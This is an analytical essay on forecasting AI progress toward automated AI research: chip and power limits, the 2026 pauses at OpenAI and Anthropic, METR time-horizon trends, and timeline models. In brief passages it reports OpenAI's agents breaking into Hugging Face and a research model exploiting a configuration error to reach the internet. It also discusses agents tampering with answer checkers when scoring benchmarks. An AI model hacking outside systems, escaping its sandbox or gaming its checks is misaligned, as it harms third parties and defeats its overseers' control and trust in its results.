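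A developer with enough money still needs factories that can make its chips and power stations that can run them. A forecaster can check a plan by calculating how many chips and how much power its training compute requires. Pretraining the one-trillion-parameter network mentioned earlier takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the developer needs roughly 35,000 chips to finish in that time. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster draws about 49 megawatts, which a large industrial site might use.

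A run 100 times bigger would take about 3.5 million of these chips and 4.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $104 billion. The developer could halve the number of chips by training for 200 days, wait for chips that do more work per watt, or find a training method that needs fewer operations. A shortage of chips or power would therefore be more likely to delay a project than to end it, unless the shortage were extreme.

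Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined these limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 1,700 times the size of the example run, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch considered four constraints: power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (the delay as data moves around a huge cluster). It expected power and chip manufacturing to limit training first. It noted that developers would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so this forecast is conditional too. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments suggest that at least one developer is willing. The study is two years old, though, and many things could still disrupt supply. For example, a war in Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, could cut off every developer at once.

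The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on a particular path of spending on compute, which the phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" leaves out. Halstead wrote in August that nobody had updated the model's inputs since the previous December and that he now expected more investment. A reader who expects less spending than the model assumes should move the group's dates later, even if she is sure nobody will deliberately slow down.

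Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that inputs are not currently holding it back. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Growing compute may still support the ordinary pace of progress, even if it doesn't explain the increase. METR also found no bottlenecks, such as limits on compute or data. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

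### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident and early evidence about Astra led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October.

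Anthropic has delayed an earlier stage of training, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, UA.News reports.

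| | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests of its defences by teams of agents |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

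The last column matters because a developer that stops one kind of work can make progress on another. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up for some of Anthropic's delay, though by no means all of it. But postponing pretraining may set a developer back especially far. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted a substantial increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly in pretraining, and large returns from it.

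Some effects also outlast the pause. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used to run the models it covers. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can keep using older models during that time, so the loss is probably small.

A developer can hold back a release without stopping development, so a postponed release doesn't count as a delay if the forecast is about when a system first exists inside a company. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns, but the model already existed, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, but its employees had been using it since 24 February. In an April survey, they estimated on average that it made their coding about four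 times as fast.

Outsiders have to take the companies' word for most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see pretraining start. The delay was also partly known already, since Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The post does accept that something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right about the incentives, but it supports only the fact of a delay, not its exact length.

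### Whether anyone will stop the developers

So far developers have slowed down voluntarily, and their leaders now say that voluntary slowing isn't enough. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A developer that needed four more generations of models would wait 8 to 12 months in total, but its work would be delayed by less than that if it kept working with older models.

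Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders support a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

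The US government has refused to impose limits. President Trump responded in September that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Congress is divided, and Garekar thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident.

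The administration has a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set when officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of these milestones limits a model's capabilities or the compute used to train it. An American law that stops OpenAI before March 2028 therefore looks unlikely at the moment, but a disaster could change that quickly.

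Another weakness of voluntary pauses is that rivals can keep going. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the leader would finish an automated researcher in January 2028 and its closest rival in April. If the leader stops for a year, it finishes in January 2029, but the rival still finishes in April 2028, so the pause delays the world's first automated researcher by only three months. This is why Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

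### What a pause changes

A pause delays the date at which a developer could reach its goal, but it doesn't show that the developer's methods have failed. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it was 11 days behind but still had its researchers, its chips and everything it had learned.

The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days. The forecaster who gave OpenAI a 14% chance of building its researcher by the end of March 2028 added about 1.3 percentage points for each month after the end of 2027. If she had made her forecast before the pauses, and the pauses had stopped all progress, she would now lower it to about 13%. Her estimate of whether OpenAI can ever build the system would stay the same.

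The reason for a pause can even suggest that the goal is closer. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because Astra looked more dangerous than earlier models, and a disappointing model would have given it less to worry about. The forecaster might reasonably move her date later because of the lost time and earlier because of what the pause revealed about the model, and the second change could be larger.

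A pause could be evidence that a goal is less feasible if the company were using safety as an excuse for a failed training run. Anthropic's disclosure to investors makes that less likely in its case, but it is worth checking when a delay keeps getting longer and no new model appears.

Repeated pauses would also matter for a goal that includes safety, as OpenAI's does. If OpenAI kept pausing because it could not monitor its agents, that would increasingly suggest that it could not build a supervised researcher with its current methods.

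## Estimates that start from measured capability

A capability-first estimate starts with what AI systems can measurably do, and only then compares the result with the developer's goal and date. This order keeps a forecaster from starting from OpenAI's target date of March 2028 and adjusting it only a little. She chooses a measure of capability, fits a trend to past scores, decides what score the goal requires, and finds the date when the trend reaches that score. The arithmetic is easy, and most disagreement is about whether the measure captures the right ability and how high the required score should be.

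### How METR measures time horizons

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Length here means human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

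In a blog post with the same title, METR (2025) gave two reasons for measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and the time people took on a task was a good predictor of whether an agent would succeed at it.

The curve has roughly this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

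P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Those two values make k about 0.84. If the curve holds that far out, the model has a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a working month, or about 167 hours. A developer who can check results automatically could have the model attempt such a task ten times and keep any success, although copies of one model will often fail in the same places.

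### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time to a goal is:

time to goal = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

On the loose reading, OpenAI's goal was an agent that finishes one-month projects half the time, which is a 50% horizon of 167 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes log2(167/16), or 3.4, doublings.

METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In January 2026, using new tasks and more models, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and several later estimates were about four months. The 3.4 doublings would take 24 months at the seven-month rate, 13.5 months at the four-month rate, and 10 months at the 89-day rate.

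The starting values have changed since then. On 20 November, METR published estimates from a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a horizon of one working month is 2.1 doublings away.

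The table shows how many months each starting point implies. Its last two rows use figures from *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam. One is the 80% horizon that current models should have if benchmark trends hold, and the other is his estimate for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually give to agents.

| Starting point | Present horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 89 days | Every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
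|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 | 12 | 13.5 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% | 40 hours | 2.1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 17 | 21 | 23 | 40 |
| Current models on benchmarks, 80% | 8.8 hours | 4.2 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 30 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% | 16 minutes | 9.3 | 27 | 33 | 37 | 65 |

The months are counted from the date of the starting system, not the date of the calculation. Astra came out in September 2026, so at the current rate the trend reaches a month-long horizon in April 2027, almost a year before OpenAI's deadline. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is for October 2026, and at 3.6 or four months per doubling, the trend from there reaches a month-long horizon in the second half of 2029.

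Small errors in the starting value have little effect on the forecast. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later that month METR measured the same model at 5 hours 20 minutes with its new task suite, a difference of about two weeks of progress. A twofold error in the starting value shifts the forecast by only one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time itself affects every future doubling.

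The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post on the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been increasing reinforcement learning from a small base and can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute. The argument is plausible, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, still equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

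### Weak points of the measure

In May, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had few very long tasks, so it gave Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Such estimates are weaker evidence than timing people on the tasks, but timing a month-long task means paying an expert for a month, or several experts to measure how much people differ.

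Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 long tasks, four of them by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Its success rate is 50% if those four count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 38% if they are dropped. If success declines with task length as it did for Mythos Preview, counting them as failures rather than successes shortens the horizon by a factor of 2.7, which is nearly six months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

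A more basic problem is that the tasks are cleaner than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic and objects to people using the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A benchmark needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models get the most training on the kind of work the benchmark measures.

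METR's November update tried to correct for this by including work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse on it. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiment to run is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug, so a forecaster who treats the software horizon as a research horizon will probably predict too early a date.

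### The capabilities index as a trend

A forecaster can avoid relying on one set of tasks by using a capabilities index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Lee's scores by subject, Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but gets 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. For a forecast about automated AI research, the software score is probably more relevant than the overall one.

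Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so Epoch's rate implies a doubling every 4.3 months and OpenAI's implies one every 3.7 months. These doubling times agree well with METR's figures, but they are only partly independent of them, since the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

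The index is useful for models that METR hasn't tested and for abilities beyond the range of METR's tasks, but nobody knows what score an automated researcher would need. A forecaster could use the rule of thumb to calculate that an 80% horizon of one month is 21 points above today's best models. That calculation has all the problems of the time horizon, plus the uncertainty of the conversion.

Gregory Lewis raises a deeper objection in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (August 2026), where he argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If he is right, a straight line on a chart of the index is weak evidence that progress is steady. Human working time is a better unit because it means something outside the benchmark. Even so, going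 from one hour to two may be a very different kind of improvement from going from one month to two.

### Benchmarks against real work

Naam thinks forecasters should stop relying on benchmarks now that there is data from real work. He uses OpenAI's monthly success rates by task length and a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

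Horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The *AI 2027* scenario is off by more than a factor of 100. Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. An "eight-hour" METR task could therefore take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave the ECI horizons three or four times as long as the companies' figures. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, and adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

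Epoch AI found a similar problem when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The best reply to Naam is to accept his 33-fold gap but dispute his growth rate. A gap of that size is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so it delays the forecast without changing its general direction. Naam himself notes that under exponential growth, even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His case for a much later date therefore depends on slow real-world progress, and OpenAI's figures give mixed evidence on whether progress is slow.

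Between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. We can convert these rates into rough time horizons with the formula for METR's curve, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
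| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, progress on real research tasks is only a little slower than on METR's benchmark. At 80% it is very slow, as Naam says, but the 80% row is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the same method would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes.

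The two rows can differ because agents fail at many real tasks for reasons unrelated to the tasks' length. Suppose 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and being able to do longer tasks won't help much with that. Naam's adjustment should remove some of this effect, but it is hard to know how much.

Changes in what researchers delegate, which OpenAI warns about, could bias the figures in either direction. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now give them harder jobs of the same length, and overstate it if researchers give them more of the jobs they are good at.

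Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do unaided in a real research group. Whether that rules out a developer's goal depends on the success rate the goal requires. For the loose reading of OpenAI's goal, a forecaster could start from a horizon of 133 minutes that doubles every five months, which gives May 2029, 14 months after the deadline. Weekly guidance from people would bring that date forward. For a goal that requires 80% success without help, Naam's figures imply a much later date.

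### The AI Futures Model

A simple extrapolation assumes that the doubling time will stay constant. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model the group built to relax that assumption.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles. Growth in chips, researchers and investment also raises it. The group expects growth in some of those inputs to slow, which would make effective compute grow more slowly, but it also expects AI to do more and more of the research, which would speed that growth up.

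The original version of the model estimated the date of an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the level that the forecaster thinks the milestone requires. After that milestone, the model tracks both coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments. Automated coding speeds up experiments, but each one still needs compute, so choosing them well gradually becomes more important. In the model, the AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher once it matches the best human researcher at choosing experiments.

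After that, progress may speed up or stall. New ideas become harder to find as research advances, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If its research taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Across many simulations with different parameter values, the model's outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a stall that lasts until more compute arrives.

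In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, partly because nobody knows what time horizon it would need. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was then 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

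The other method uses the leading company's annualised revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is a very indirect measure of coding ability, since it also depends on prices and on how much compute goes to customers. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they admit that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

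### How one parameter can add 21 years

The original time-horizon method has a parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, that sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is relative to the one before. If the factor is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress. If it is below 1, doublings get easier and growth is superexponential (faster than exponential). If it is above 1, doublings get harder.

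The model measures this difficulty in effective compute, but calendar time makes the arithmetic easier to follow. If the first doubling takes T months and the factor is d, then n doublings take:

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months (T = 4) and the goal is ten doublings away, enough to take an 80% horizon from 3.1 hours to about a year and a half of work. If every doubling takes the same time (d = 1), reaching the goal takes 40 months. It takes 26 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before (d = 0.9), and 64 months if each is 10% longer (d = 1.1).

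It is hard to tell from past data which value is right. After three doublings, the trends for 0.9 and 1.1 are less than two and a half months apart, and a dispute about how to count cheating could obscure a difference that small. By the tenth doubling, they are more than three years apart. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing this parameter in the full model could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

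The AI Futures Project argues for a factor below 1 because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. With a factor of 0.9, the horizon in the example becomes infinite after 40 months. But the argument only shows that the trend must bend upward at some point if such an AI ever exists, not that the bend has started or that it comes before the Automated Coder.

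### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR published his simpler model in February 2026 because he thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand and far too sensitive to the time horizon. His has eight and does not use time horizons at all. Two equations do most of the work:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so human labour counts double if AI does half the tasks and a hundredfold if AI does 99% of them. The exponents α and ζ set how much additional labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

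The second equation gives the automated share. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v sets how quickly the share rises as AI improves, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the share between 0 and 1. To be conservative, Kwa deliberately chose a form in which the share can approach 100% but never reach it. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI can automate all coding at some finite level of ability.

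Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, that software was getting five times as efficient each year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Together, those rates multiply effective compute by 13 each year. By a rough calculation using the midpoints of his ranges for the automated share (about 38%) and the speed of automation, reaching 99% requires about 2 million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. In the full model, compute growth slows after 2029 while automated research speeds up software progress, and the median date is in 2032.

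The predicted date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly improvements get harder and how quickly automation follows from better AI. Kwa found that both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it, took many of his parameter values from other timelines models, and doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because there was so little automation before 2025. The model also treats research taste as part of the same skill as coding. If the last 1% of tasks includes deciding what to investigate, a company could reach 99% automation and still depend on its best researchers. The model does show that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require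 superexponential growth in the time horizon.

### How the AI Futures forecasts have moved

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later once and earlier three times.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 (the model's medians) | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | A less generous estimate of how much partial automation speeds up research |
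| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Estimates from uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's study inside Anthropic |

The series began with *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-writers, summarised it as an intelligence explosion that passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. With Lifland's parameters, the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own estimate was already later, at 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

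He was right about that. In December 2025 the group improved how its model handled AI's contribution to research, and its forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The group said these improvements had changed its views more than all the new evidence about AI since April.

The April 2026 change was based more on data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's new task suite showed a faster trend and that three new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him and not because of a benchmark result. At four months per doubling, that alone brings his forecast forward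 by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

In August the group also judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as its original scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted. By November it thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which pointed to a speed-up that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

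A forecaster should change her mind a lot when something she considered 4% likely happens. But three years is a big revision to base mainly on one study, especially for a group whose previous biggest revision came from correcting its own model. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters revised in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under".

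## Whether AI speeds up its own development

In the study that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts, METR tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The most ambitious goals depend on such a speedup. OpenAI might build a supervised AI researcher if current trends merely continue, but forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 assume that AI will do much of the work needed to build it.

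Suppose a developer's goal is three years away at the historical pace. If the developer now moves at 1.3 times that pace, it needs 2.3 years, and at 1.9 times, 1.6 years. The pace may also keep rising. If it starts at 1.9 and doubles every year, then in T years the developer gets through this many years' worth of ordinary progress:

1.9 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

This reaches 3 when T is about 1.1. The difference is much bigger for a goal ten years away, which takes 5.3 years at a constant pace of 1.9 but 2.2 years if the pace doubles annually. For distant goals like superintelligence, whether a developer is still speeding up therefore matters more than how fast it is moving today.

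### From faster researchers to faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises its users' output. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in an earlier period. An uplift of seven produces an acceleration of less than seven, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

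L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, from people or AI. C is experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than train the final model. If AI doubles L while C stays the same, software progress speeds up by only 46%. A sevenfold increase in L makes it 2.9 times as fast.

The effect on capability is smaller again, because models also improve through bigger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those any bigger. If software accounts for two thirds of ordinary progress and training compute for the rest, a sevenfold uplift gives an acceleration of:

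1/3 + 2/3 × 7^0.55 = 2.3

Even that wouldn't last, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Kwa's timelines model has a term for this, and we can add the same term here:

pace of software progress = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45 × S^(−β)

S is how efficient the software is, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant. Suppose β is 0.5 and software ordinarily becomes five times as efficient each year. If AI suddenly made every researcher seven times as productive and then stopped improving, software progress would jump to 2.9 times its old pace, then slow down as the easy ideas ran out. The pace would eventually return to normal, with software about 16 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

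A developer can keep up a faster pace only if AI keeps making its researchers more productive. With these numbers and no extra chips, L has to nearly double every time software efficiency doubles, just to keep progress from slowing. If L grows faster than that, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and recursive self-improvement sustains itself. If it grows more slowly, the speed-up fades unless the developer adds people or chips. This threshold depends heavily on β, which is very uncertain, so the model is more useful for showing what to look for than for predicting an intelligence explosion.

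### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data they saw:

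- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become
- training compute in many areas of the company's work
- headcount, and which staff had contributed which advances
- internal surveys of AI uplift, team by team
- the amount of code that staff produced, and spending on AI agents
- documents about research that AI had done autonomously

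Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, but no other outside group is known to have seen this much of how a frontier developer does its research.

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's current rate of improvement is double its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team members disagreed about the estimate, but most came to accept it.

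The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

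Mowshowitz thinks the internal scores of Anthropic's unreleased models also rule out the possibility that the company made one lucky jump and then carried on at its usual pace. He considers that a valid argument when only public models were available. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, which is about five months of progress, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the line.

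A weakness of the estimate is that it varies with METR's analysis choices, from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth than 1.9.

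METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace, and without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although they described "signs of life".

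METR found no bottlenecks that would limit algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, which they did.

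Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The worry is reasonable, and people who want AI development to slow down should share it, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason.

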